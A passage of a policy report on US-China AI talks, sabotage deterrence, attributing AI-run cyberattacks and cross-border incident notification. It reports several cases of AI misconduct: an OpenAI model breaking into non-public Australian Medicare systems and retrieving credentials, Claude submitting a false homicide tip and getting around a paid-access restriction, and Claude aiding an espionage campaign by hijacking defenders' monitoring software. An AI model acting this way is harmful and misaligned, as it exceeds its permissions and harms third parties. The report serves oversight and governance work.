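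Officials have since given different accounts of what they want to discuss. Bessent set out American expectations in a speech on 10 November, which The Straits Times covered in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The fullest Chinese description comes from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster. Yuyuan Tantian spoke to people involved in the negotiations, and Wallstreetcn republished its report in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*.

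| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| **Name of the talks** | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| **Next exchange** | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| **Channel** | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| **Hopes for the talks** | Swap methods for testing models before release; keep human judgment in command | Grade risks together; settle which incidents to report, how fast, and what follows if a side fails to report |
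| **Wider cooperation** | Must not become global governance | Should give more countries a voice |

The names probably matter less than they seem to, since Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. The last two rows show a real difference. The Chinese account includes a call for binding rules on reporting, while Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails.

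In his November speech, Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that the two sides had agreed on a direct way to alert each other to serious incidents. He also warned that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify or what either side would have to do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) had noted the missing threshold on the day of the announcement, in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

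These gaps could make the channel useless in an emergency. If the US Treasury staffed the American end because Bessent negotiated the deal, a warning about a drone would reach people who deal with trade. If the foreign ministry ran the Chinese end, its diplomats might have to find the right general before they could answer. The two countries' armed forces are working on a separate arrangement, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) reports that they agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". A runaway civilian model that broke into a military network could fall under both arrangements, and each office might assume the other was handling it.

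It is unclear whether the dialogue took place in November as planned. Bessent had said the Shenzhen summit would advance it, and Trump and Xi discussed military AI there. But AsiaOne's report on the summit mentions no separate session, and on 24 November, five days after the leaders met, the caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still gave November as the date of the next dialogue. The two presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

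Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told ThePrint that results would probably be limited, but that a channel for sharing observations and jointly monitoring incidents would be an important starting point. That seems fair, provided the two governments work out the details before they need the channel. They could begin with a weekly test message, which wouldn't require them to agree on what counts as an incident.

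### Sabotage as deterrence

Some strategists think fear of a rival's lead could keep the peace. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call their version *mutual assured AI malfunction*. A state that made an aggressive bid for dominance through AI would have to expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They could start with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, and escalate to bombing data centres. Because large AI projects are hard to hide and easy to damage, each state would hold back. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the great powers are already in roughly this position.

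The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither nuclear power will attack because the other would destroy it in return. But nuclear retaliation follows an obvious attack, while sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds, so it depends on a guess about how close the rival is. A government that guessed wrong might attack an ordinary commercial project or wait too long. Secret improvements in training methods would make guessing harder because they don't require new buildings that satellites could photograph.

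Covert sabotage that engineers mistake for an ordinary fault delays their project but deters nobody. The reverse mistake is more dangerous, since a training run that failed by itself could look like an attack and provoke retaliation. Proving who was responsible might take months.

The theory therefore depends on a good deal of communication between enemies. States would have to say in advance which projects they would not tolerate, so that rivals could avoid those projects. They would need a shared understanding of the steps between a cyberattack on a data centre and a war, so that one didn't automatically lead to the other. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves want a clear escalation ladder, and data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. An accused state would also need a way to show that its project was harmless or had stopped, probably by letting someone inspect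 it.

The US–China channel covers little of this. Bessent has described it as a way for each country to report incidents involving its own models, so it is not clear that it would carry a warning about the other country's models. American policy will also complicate the talks that might settle such questions. In the interview where he announced the agreement on human control, Bessent said that American AI labs needed to keep their technological lead over China. This theory predicts that China would consider sabotage in that situation.

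## How could a harmful act be traced to a runaway system, a rogue operator or a state?

A government that suspects sabotage needs to know who is responsible before it retaliates. *Attribution* means establishing who is responsible for a harmful act, with enough evidence to support a public accusation or a legal response. If AI carried out the act, investigators have to establish which system acted, who directed it (if anyone did) and whether a state is legally responsible.

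Answering one of these questions may not help much with the others. For example, an American company's model might attack a hospital from a Brazilian server on behalf of a criminal in Spain. Identifying the model wouldn't identify the criminal, and none of the three governments would necessarily have done anything wrong. For state cyber operations, *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) similarly makes independent findings on whose system acted, who deployed it and who commanded the deployment. It concludes that public evidence can't show who commanded Chinese operations, because no public record documents the chain of command.

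### Evidence of which system acted and who ran it

The victim and the AI company usually hold different parts of the evidence. The victim's logs record what the attacker did and from which network addresses. The company's logs record the model's inputs and outputs and which account made the request. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) points out that the victim doesn't know which company to ask, and the company doesn't know which of its many sessions to examine. Hugging Face and OpenAI investigated the attack on Hugging Face separately, and the source became clear only when they compared findings.

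Chocron and colleagues propose tracing an AI agent to an account by planting a marker in something the agent will read. An authorised party, such as a police force, plants a distinctive string, for example an odd reference code in a support message. It then asks AI companies to search their logs for that string within a short period, and a match leads to an account. Because a careful attacker might filter out odd strings, the researchers also designed markers that depend on meaning, such as an unusual combination of subject, layout and style on a web page. Removing those would also remove information the agent needs for its task.

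The simple markers worked almost perfectly when the operator wasn't trying to hide. But investigators have to reach the agent while it is still active, and whoever used the account they find may have given a false name or logged in with a stolen password.

Payment and computing records can connect an account to a person. A bank may know who owns the card that paid for it, and a cloud provider may know who rented the server. A runaway system might have no paying customer to trace. IAPS's *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* considers how such systems could support themselves by committing fraud, hijacking computers to mine cryptocurrency, or exploiting cloud services. Human criminals also do these things, so the lack of a paying customer wouldn't prove that no person was directing the system.

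Some of the tracing would be easier if every agent carried a credential naming its operator. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) finds that existing technical protocols don't establish which legal person an agent acts for, or whether it has authority to act, at the speed agents work. Better credentials would help trace accidents by honest operators, but a spy could leave them out or steal someone else's. Csernatoni and Pawlak describe Moltbook, a platform where about 17,000 people ran more than 1.5 million agent accounts. A badly configured database exposed 1.5 million access tokens, which such agents use to prove their identity.

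Analysts also recognise hacking groups by their habits, such as which tools they prefer. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could copy those habits. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the public profiles of five groups linked to Russia, China and North Korea, and had it attack practice networks defended by AI systems. It failed in all ten attempts on a military network but succeeded in all ten on a company network. In the successful attacks, 55–80% of its techniques matched the profile of the group it was imitating.

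Experienced analysts might still have identified the right group, since they look at more than technique. But in eight of the ten successful attacks, Claude took over the defenders' own monitoring software and used it to send commands, a technique that wasn't in any group's profile. An attacker's habits may therefore become better evidence of which model acted but worse evidence of who was using it.

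Intelligence agencies can sometimes find out who ordered a harmful act by intercepting messages or recruiting informants. No AI company's logs would show who gave the order. But governments are less willing to share this intelligence than any other evidence.

### When the model is open-weight or stolen

If an attacker privately runs a stolen model, or an open-weight one that anyone can download, much of this evidence disappears:

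| Evidence | What it can show | If the attacker runs the model privately |
|---|---|---|
| **AI company's logs** | Session, account and requests | Lost |
| **Payments for the model** | Who controls the account | Lost |
| **Cloud records** | Who rented the computers | Remain if the attacker rents computers |
| **Agent credentials** | Who claims to operate the agent | Remain only if the operator chooses to use them |
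| **Victim's logs** | What the agent did, and when | Remain |
| **Intelligence** | Who gave the orders | Remains |

Chocron and colleagues exclude privately run models from their method but include open-weight models that a hosting company runs for customers. A developer might recognise its own stolen model from its behaviour, but that would not show who stole it.

Attackers still have a reason to use commercial services, because these offer the strongest models. As open-weight models improve, that reason will weaken, and investigators will depend more on intelligence that other countries can't check.

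### The 2025 espionage case

The best-known public attempt to attribute an AI-run attack to a state is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In mid-September 2025 the company discovered that a group was using its programming agent, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. A handful of the intrusions succeeded. The operators had told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, notified victims and worked with the authorities.

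Anthropic had strong evidence of which system acted, because Claude ran on Anthropic's own service. It could also see that people were in charge. They chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work, at several operations a second. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack.

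There is much less public evidence of state involvement. Anthropic named the group GTG-1002 and called it Chinese state-sponsored, but didn't explain in its report how it reached that conclusion. Jacob Klein, who leads its threat intelligence team, gave some reasons in an interview for CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. The group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and its targets matched the likely interests of China's Ministry of State Security. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said he couldn't disclose everything.

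Regular working hours suggest salaried staff, but those staff could work for a private contractor or a ministry, and anyone could fake the hours. Overlapping infrastructure is better evidence because it is harder to fake. But outsiders couldn't assess it because Anthropic published no *indicators of compromise*, the technical traces, such as network addresses, that other organisations use to look for the same attacker.

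Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, noted that without indicators of the attack, organisations could not tell whether they had also been victims. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic's report contained nothing defenders could act on, and a consultant quoted in The Stack said it lacked even an "attribution hint". Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attack but wanted more detail.

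Much of this criticism was about how much the AI had done, rather than whether China was behind it. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, did find it odd that a Chinese state group would use an American company's model instead of a private one, since the company was likely to notice. She suggested that the hackers wanted Washington to see them. Someone who wanted China to get the blame could also have chosen an American model, and the published evidence doesn't rule that out.

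The House Homeland Security Committee (2025) repeated Anthropic's attribution when it asked the company to testify, without waiting for more evidence. China's foreign ministry complained of "accusations made without evidence", according to The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025). DGAP, a German foreign policy institute, observes that China, Iran and Russia have often answered such accusations this way. But a month earlier, China had itself accused the US National Security Agency of hacking its national time centre, and Fortune (2025) reported that a Chinese ministry said it had proof but didn't provide it.

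### When a state is answerable

"State-sponsored" is not a legal category. The rules are in the United Nations' *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*, which sets out several ways in which conduct can count as a state's own:

- *State organs.* A state answers for its armed forces, intelligence agencies and other organs, even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions.
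- *Private bodies with public powers.* It also answers for bodies that its law empowers to exercise governmental authority, such as a security firm with an official role in national cyber defence.
- *Instruction, direction or control.* It answers for private people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control.
- *Adoption.* It answers for other conduct if it later acknowledges and adopts that conduct as its own.

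International courts have disagreed for decades about how much control a state must have over a group to be responsible for the group's acts. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held the United States responsible for its own support of the contras, a Nicaraguan rebel group, but not for everything they did, because general dependence and support were not enough (International Law Commission, 2001). Under this test of *effective control*, a state must control the particular operation. In the Tadić case, an appeals chamber of the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia preferred *overall control*, which requires help with planning and supervision as well as money and equipment.

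*The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by Chinese and European lawyers, concludes that effective control remains the majority view. It says overall control might suit cyberattacks better because states often work through deniable groups, but would still not cover hackers with no real organisation.

If the people behind GTG-1002 were officers of the Ministry of State Security, China would be responsible for what they did. If they were contractors, an accuser would have to show that the ministry had instructed, directed or controlled them. Showing that it had funded, equipped or tolerated them would not be enough. In September 2026, US agencies said Chinese companies had extracted capabilities from American models "likely with Chinese government awareness", according to AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’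 AI distillation*. That accusation does not establish legal responsibility, because a government can be aware of what companies are doing without instructing, directing or controlling them.

Adoption also has a high threshold, because a government has to accept responsibility clearly and at the highest level. Merely welcoming the result doesn't count. In 1980 the International Court of Justice held Iran responsible for the occupation of the American embassy in Tehran after its leaders endorsed the militants' actions. A government that publicly adopted an escaped AI system's attack and decided to continue it might likewise be held responsible.

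### Systems that act on no one's instructions

The rule on instruction and control covers a "person or group of persons". An AI system is neither, and a runaway one is not following instructions that could be traced to a government.

This matters less if an army or intelligence agency deployed the system. The Australian Army Research Centre regards autonomous cyber capabilities as tools that people use, so the state would answer for them as it does for its military's other conduct. It would be responsible even if the system acted against instructions, just as it is when a soldier disobeys orders. Some lawyers would treat a fully autonomous weapon as if it were a state organ, which leads to much the same result.

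Balsillie Papers' *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* argues that attribution depends on identifiable human intent, which is missing when automated defences act by themselves. That is probably too strong, because the UN articles require an act or omission that belongs to the state and breaches an obligation, but not, as a general rule, intent. A state might plead *force majeure*, claiming that an irresistible force or unforeseen event made it impossible to comply. But the plea fails if the state's own conduct caused the situation or if it had accepted the risk. Both exceptions would be a problem for a government that released an autonomous attack agent.

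The main gap in accountability arises when a private company's system escapes and carries out an attack. Investigators might know exactly which model acted, who built it and where it was running, and still find no state answerable, because neither the company nor its home government directed the attack.

A duty of *due diligence* could fill part of this gap. It would require states to make reasonable efforts to prevent harm from their territory, without requiring them to succeed. An article in Just Security argues that the duty covers harm that AI agents cause abroad through malfunction or misuse. The European members of Chen and colleagues' group believe a state must at least stop an ongoing wrongful operation that uses its infrastructure.

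An accuser would then have to show what the government knew and could have done, instead of who controlled the system. Suppose a country received a credible warning that a runaway model was attacking hospitals from one of its data centres, and left the model running for three days. It might have breached the duty by failing to act, even though the attack wasn't its own. A government that had no warning, or no practical way to intervene, would have a good defence. How far the duty extends to AI is also unsettled, so the duty isn't yet a dependable remedy.

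A victim may not always need to identify who is responsible before acting. The UN articles allow a plea of *necessity* when breaking an obligation is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger. A state might use this plea to justify disabling a foreign server that was running a runaway system. It could not use the plea if disabling the server would seriously harm another state's essential interests, or if it had contributed to the danger itself.

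### How sure does a government have to be?

Investigators will often have to compare explanations before they have conclusive evidence. Suppose they start by assigning a 60% probability that a rogue operator is behind an attack, 30% that a state is and 10% that an autonomous system is. The AI company then suspends the accounts involved, but the activity continues.

That would be surprising if one criminal had depended on those accounts. A state is more likely to have spare accounts or its own models, and an autonomous system might already have copies elsewhere. Bayes' rule combines the two considerations by multiplying each starting probability by the chance of the new evidence under that explanation, then dividing by the total. The figures are illustrative:

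| Explanation | Starting probability | Chance that activity continues | Product | New probability |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| **Rogue operator** | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.23 |
| **State** | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.46 |
| **Autonomous system** | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| **Total** | 1.00 | | 0.26 | 1.00 |

A state is now the most likely single explanation, but the probability that a state is responsible is still below 50%. A headline calling a state the "most likely culprit" would be accurate, but retaliation on that basis would probably hit the wrong target.

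Now suppose analysts find that the attacker's techniques match those of a known state group. If the chance of a match is 0.6 when the state is responsible and 0.1 otherwise, the probability that a state was responsible rises to 0.84. If AI makes imitation easy enough to raise the 0.1 to 0.3, the probability reaches only 0.63. The example treats the explanations as mutually exclusive, but a state could release an agent and then lose control of it.

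International law sets no single standard of proof. Chen and colleagues describe the prevailing view as a sliding scale, on which a more severe response needs stronger evidence. In the version that ComplexDiscovery's *Who Did It?* summarises, *countermeasures* (otherwise unlawful steps to make a state meet its obligations) would need evidence that the state was more likely than not responsible, and self-defence would need clear and convincing evidence. The 0.46 in the example meets neither standard, while 0.63 might be enough for countermeasures. A state that acts on a mistaken attribution may itself break the law.

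Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* describes an American presidential memorandum from August 2026 that lets approved companies, under federal control, carry out cyber operations against foreign criminal groups. Officials will assume that a group has no ties to a foreign government unless intelligence agencies clearly show that it does. With a 0.46 probability of state involvement, the agencies might be unable to show such ties, and a company could attack another government's hackers. The memorandum prohibits operations likely to kill people or amount to an armed attack, but a smaller mistake could still provoke retaliation.

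### Would an independent body help?

Chesterman's proposed AI agency would have attribution as one of its jobs. Others have suggested separate bodies to attribute cyberattacks in general. In 2017 Microsoft called for an independent organisation that would investigate attacks by states and publish its evidence. The same year, researchers at RAND proposed a consortium that would exclude governments from membership to make its findings more credible. Governments have not given any such body a general mandate.

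More recent efforts require less of governments. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, recommends that states improve their ability to investigate incidents and preserve evidence. SWP's *The Attribution Dividend* (2024) proposes coordinating technical, political and legal attribution across the European Union. That could help smaller members, but China would be very unlikely to see the result as neutral. A taskforce described in RUSI's *Public Cyber Attribution in the Global South* is studying how other countries make accusations and whether Western governments are ready to engage with them.

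An international body would struggle to prove who gave an order, because states are unlikely to reveal their sources. Chen and colleagues found no government whose published position accepts a legal duty to disclose the evidence behind a public accusation. The body could do more to establish which system acted and which account ran it, because companies and victims hold that evidence. It could also serve as the authorised party in Chocron and colleagues' method, and governments could then add their own intelligence about state involvement.

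This would work only if the companies gave it honest answers, which Chocron and colleagues assume. Neither China nor the United States would have much reason to trust a summary of logs from the other's companies, so investigators would need to examine the original records in both countries.

Attribution would also require rules of evidence, and Chen and colleagues' group disagreed about them. Its Chinese members argued that governments should not base public accusations on illegally obtained evidence, such as data from hacking the suspect's network. Its European members thought a government could use such evidence but would have to answer separately for how it was obtained. The Chinese view would require an attribution body to ignore some of the best intelligence, while the European view might reward the states that spy most.

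Findings can have consequences even if the accused state rejects them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has had a team to identify perpetrators since 2018. In 2020 the team found reasonable grounds to believe that Syria's air force had used chemical weapons at Ltamenah in 2017. Syria and Russia rejected the finding, but it helped bring about Syria's suspension in 2021. A similar finding against the United States or China would be much harder to act on, but it might still help other countries decide whether to join in retaliation, especially if the evidence pointed to a runaway system rather than the suspected state. AI companies keep their logs for a limited time, so investigators would need the right to have them preserved from the day of the incident.

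## When and how should one country warn others of an AI incident?

Investigators can't ask an AI company to preserve its logs until they know something has happened. *Notification* is a prompt formal warning from one state or company to others that an incident has or may have occurred. The sender doesn't have to know who was responsible. Governments have long had to warn each other about nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks, but no treaty yet requires them to do so for AI incidents in general.

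### The nuclear accident convention

A reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. Two days later, radiation alarms went off at a Swedish power station more than 1,000 kilometres away. The Soviet Union announced the accident that evening, after Sweden had made enquiries. By the end of October, the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident was in force. It works in four steps:

1. *Trigger.* A state must give notice if an accident has released radioactive material, or probably will, and the material could cross a border in amounts that matter for another country's safety.
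2. *First warning.* The state tells the IAEA and the countries at risk "forthwith". This message only has to cover what happened, when and where.
3. *Relay.* The IAEA passes the warning to its members and to any other country at risk. The agency and each state keep a contact point open at all hours.
4. *Details.* The state sends what others need to protect their people, including the probable cause, the contents of the release, the weather and radiation readings. It then sends updates and answers questions.

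A state therefore has to warn others before anyone is hurt, and can do so before it understands the accident. But the convention sets no deadline in hours and no penalty for failing to report, and it lets states decide whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons.

In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium in the air. No government had reported a release. Scientists led by Olivier Masson later traced it to the southern Urals, most likely to a plant that reprocesses nuclear fuel, but Russia denied there had been an accident. Prompt warnings can also contain errors. When Slovenia reported a coolant leak at its Krško power station in 2008, it mistakenly told some neighbours that the message was part of an exercise.

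### The health regulations

The International Health Regulations, which bind 196 states, used to cover only a few diseases. When SARS appeared in southern China in November 2002, the regulations did not require China to report it, and the World Health Organization (WHO) received its first official report in February 2003. Governments rewrote the regulations in 2005 to cover any event that might become an international emergency.

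National authorities now have 48 hours to assess an urgent report, using a flowchart called the *decision instrument*. Four diseases are always notifiable: smallpox, polio caused by wild virus, SARS and any new subtype of human influenza. A single case is enough. For other events, officials ask four questions:

- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
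- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two is yes, the country must notify WHO within 24 hours of completing the assessment. The message goes through a national contact point that must be reachable at all times. WHO can also ask a government to confirm news reports and other unofficial information, and the government has 24 hours to give a first reply.

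At the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, WHO had to ask China for information about the outbreak. On 31 December 2019, its office in China found a notice about pneumonia cases on the website of Wuhan's health commission. WHO requested details the next day, and Chinese officials provided some on 3 January. Chinese laboratories had already sequenced the virus, but its genome became public only on 11 January, when the virologist Zhang Yongzhen's team released it. The authorities closed his laboratory the next day for "rectification".

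When a country suffers for reporting quickly, other governments learn that early warnings can be risky. South Africa told WHO about the Omicron variant on 24 November 2021, and within days many governments had banned flights from southern Africa. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the bans punished the country for being good at detecting variants.

### What AI developers have to report

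AI laws have so far concentrated on what developers must tell the authorities at home or in the European Union:

| Rule | What developers report | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act** | Serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" |
| **EU code of practice** | The same incidents, graded by type | The same bodies | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches; 10 for deaths; 15 for other serious harm |
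| **California's SB 53** | "Critical safety incidents" | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| **SB 53, urgent cases** | Incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury | An appropriate authority, such as the police | 24 hours |

Neither California's law nor the EU's rules require a developer to warn a foreign government if the developer's model has entered that government's computers. California can pass reports to the federal government, which could contact the other country, but the law doesn't require either step.

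SB 53 and the AI Act also miss dangerous events that have not yet hurt anyone. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights or the loss of control of a model is a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. A third category covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. According to Gomez and colleagues, SB 53 can require a report without confirmed harm only when a model deceives its developer to get around controls. They find that the AI Act's definition of a serious incident also generally requires actual harm, with a partial exception for violations of fundamental rights.

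That exception is hard to use in an emergency. To apply it, a developer would have to work out which EU laws protect fundamental rights, what would infringe each one and how an infringement would show up in its data. The EU's rules for banks and other financial firms are easier to apply because they use measurable thresholds, such as a computer failure that affects more than 100,000 clients or lasts over 24 hours.

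### Eight criteria and ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues tried to design an *escalation criterion* for AI, meaning a rule that decides when an incident must pass from national to international handling. They started with 27 possible considerations and reduced them to eight criteria, which an assessor works through in order:

1. *AI causation.* Did an AI system help cause the incident, and how confident is the assessor?
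2. *Scope.* Do existing rules exclude this type of case, as they often do for military AI?
3. *Immediate escalation.* Did AI help someone with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did a model's weights leak, or did the developer lose control?
4. *Pattern.* Does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones? If so, the assessor judges them together.
5. *Harm.* What kind of harm has occurred, and does it reach level 4 (severe) or level 5 (catastrophic)?
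6. *Spread.* Does containing the incident require countries to work together?
7. *Irreversibility.* Has one country suffered permanent damage that affects others?
8. *Near miss.* Did a narrowly avoided incident reveal a weakness in other systems or countries?

The assessor then chooses one of three outcomes. *Escalate* means countries need to coordinate a response, *alert* means they should share information or offer help, and *discard* means no international response is necessary. The assessor escalates if any of the events in criterion 3 occurs, even if nobody has confirmed any harm, or if severe harm is spreading across borders.

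As in the health regulations, the assessor doesn't have to decide whether anyone acted deliberately, so a government could send a warning long before it had determined who was responsible.

The researchers tried the criteria on ten incidents:

| Incident | Outcome |
|---|---|
| The GTG-1002 group's use of Claude for espionage | Escalate |
| Sexualised deepfakes made with the chatbot Grok, at up to 6,700 an hour | Escalate |
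| Psychological harm to chatbot users | Escalate |
| Influence campaigns funded by Russian military intelligence | Escalate |
| Websites that planted Russian propaganda in AI training data | Escalate |
| The exposed database at Moltbook, the platform for AI agents | Alert |
| A coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer for rejecting its work | Alert |
| An alleged ricin plot in India, where AI's role was unconfirmed | Discard |
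| Israel's reported use of AI to identify military targets | Discard |
| OpenAI's alleged failure to report a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |

The criteria worked best for a serious event with a clear beginning and an obvious AI cause, such as the espionage campaign. The deepfakes show why assessors need to look for patterns. Together, the images were numerous enough to count as severe harm, but a single image might rate only 2 or 3 for severity, so a regulator who assessed each one separately would never escalate the case.

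A country that waits for confirmed harm may warn others too late. A developer may know that someone has copied its model's weights but be unable to see what the thief does with them. Victims may see the damage without knowing about the theft. Gomez and colleagues would escalate before anyone confirms harm if there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the danger and its results.

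Better triggers won't help if the people applying them don't get the information they need. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, point out that intelligence agencies and journalists found some state influence campaigns that had left no sign in any AI developer's systems. Developers are usually the first to see other dangers, but they have the least incentive to report them.

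The test shows how the criteria work in practice but not how accurate they are, because the researchers applied their own criteria and had no independent answer to compare with theirs. Two results also look doubtful. The paper says that the deepfakes and the psychological harm both passed the severity test when assessed as patterns, but also that neither reached level 4 in any single category of harm. The criteria have no way to add up harm across categories, the paper says, so another team might have sent out only an alert.

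The scope rule could cause a bigger problem, because an assessor who follows existing legal exclusions will discard most military incidents. The criteria would then be of little use in a conflict between rival states' AI systems.

### The Medicare case

In June 2026 OpenAI asked an internal model to find out how much the Australian government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The model had trouble finding the answer. At around 4 or 5 am on 19 June, it found a way into non-public parts of a Medicare statistics service run by the agency Services Australia, where it ran commands and read internal files.

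Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. At 2.42 am on 10 September, it emailed Services Australia's address for security tips from the public. Staff found the message during a daily check on the afternoon of 11 September, about 35 hours later. They began checking the claim after the weekend and confirmed on 15 September that the weakness was real. The Prime Minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute found out nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

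| Stage | Days |
|---|---:|
| Break-in to OpenAI's record of it | up to 54 |
| OpenAI's record to its email | at least 29 |
| Email to the Prime Minister's office | 9 |
| **Total** | **92** |

The Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, complained to OpenAI's chief executive that the company had taken "way too long", according to Gulf News' *Australia PM calls OpenAI health website breach ‘obviously unacceptable’* (2026). Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible for Services Australia, said that many of the messages sent to that address were hoaxes. OpenAI apologised, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026) reports that the company admitted to lawmakers on 6 October that it had handled the incident badly.

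A strict reporting deadline would have helped less than the complaints suggest, because deadlines normally start when a company discovers an incident. If OpenAI had reported this one within a day of recording it, the total delay would have fallen from 92 days to 64, and most of those 64 days would have passed before OpenAI noticed the incident. Anthropic was also slow to notice an incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first search for break-ins by its models covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed an incident from January 2026, which the company found in August.

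Under the eight criteria, the Medicare case probably leads to an alert. AI caused it and no exclusion applies. OpenAI found that its models had also accessed three other Australian bodies' websites or data in ways it was reviewing, so there may be a pattern, but the known harm was slight. The strongest reason to warn others is the near miss, since a model that breaks into one statistics service to answer a question could do the same elsewhere. The result would change to escalation if "loss of developer control" included a model doing something forbidden without its developer noticing, but the wording is ambiguous on this point.

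The health regulations' four questions, adapted to AI, would more clearly have required OpenAI or the US government to notify Australia. Two yes answers are enough, and the event was unusual and had already crossed a border. The other two answers are no, because the effect was not serious and trade restrictions were unlikely. SB 53 would probably not have required a report to anyone, because nobody was hurt and OpenAI has described no attempt by the model to deceive it.

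### The Philadelphia case

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then carry them out. On a Philadelphia police page about unsolved murders, Claude submitted a form suggesting that it might have information about a case.

The police didn't know about the false tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*, 2026), 81 days after Claude sent it. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide case* (2026) reports that the police then found the tip in the site's records, where it had been marked as spam and not forwarded to them.

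Anthropic published its account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), two days after telling the police. The company says it briefed the White House on cases involving American government websites and notified every affected agency. The other cases included Claude getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or payment.

The false tip alone needs no international response, because an American company's model contacted an American police force and the harm was minimal. But Anthropic had chosen the pages at random, so Claude could as easily have submitted a form to a foreign police force or tax office. The near-miss criterion therefore supports a short alert to other developers and governments. Without naming the police force, the alert could explain that agents told to practise on live websites may submit real forms, and advise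 developers to block submissions during tests.

### What a useful notice contains

OpenAI handled the content of its email to Services Australia better than the choice of where to send it. It explained how the model had got in and what it had read, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. But it also said it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces at length a later statement in which OpenAI said the model did retrieve credentials. Staff who relied on the email might have left those credentials in use.

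Every notice should therefore separate what the sender has confirmed from what it is still checking, and say when the next update will come. It should also identify the system, say whether the activity has stopped and name someone the recipient can call. The rest depends on what the recipient has to decide:

| Scenario | Decision for the recipient | What the notice should add |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast takeover** | Whether to search for the system and halt it | How to recognise a copy, where it may be running, what it can access, which ways of stopping it have worked, and which communication channels may be unsafe |
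| **Gradual loss of control** | Whether the same change is happening at home | What has changed and since when, the baseline, the method of measurement, and which products or services are involved |
| **Multipolar AI conflict** | Whether to treat an action as an attack | Which system acted, whether anyone ordered it, what it may do next, and what the recipient can do to stop it without causing retaliation |

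In a fast takeover, a provisional warning could be two lines long, with the details to follow. Publishing some of those details would be dangerous, since criminals could use a description of an unrepaired weakness and an escaped AI might read how people planned to find it. The nuclear convention lets states send information in confidence, and an AI agreement would need a similar rule.

A warning about gradual loss of control might come from tolerance-based monitoring and could take weeks to prepare. Suppose a country found that, without AI, its tax staff could process only half as many returns as five years earlier. Other countries using the same software would want to run the same test, so the test method would be more useful to them than an urgent alarm.

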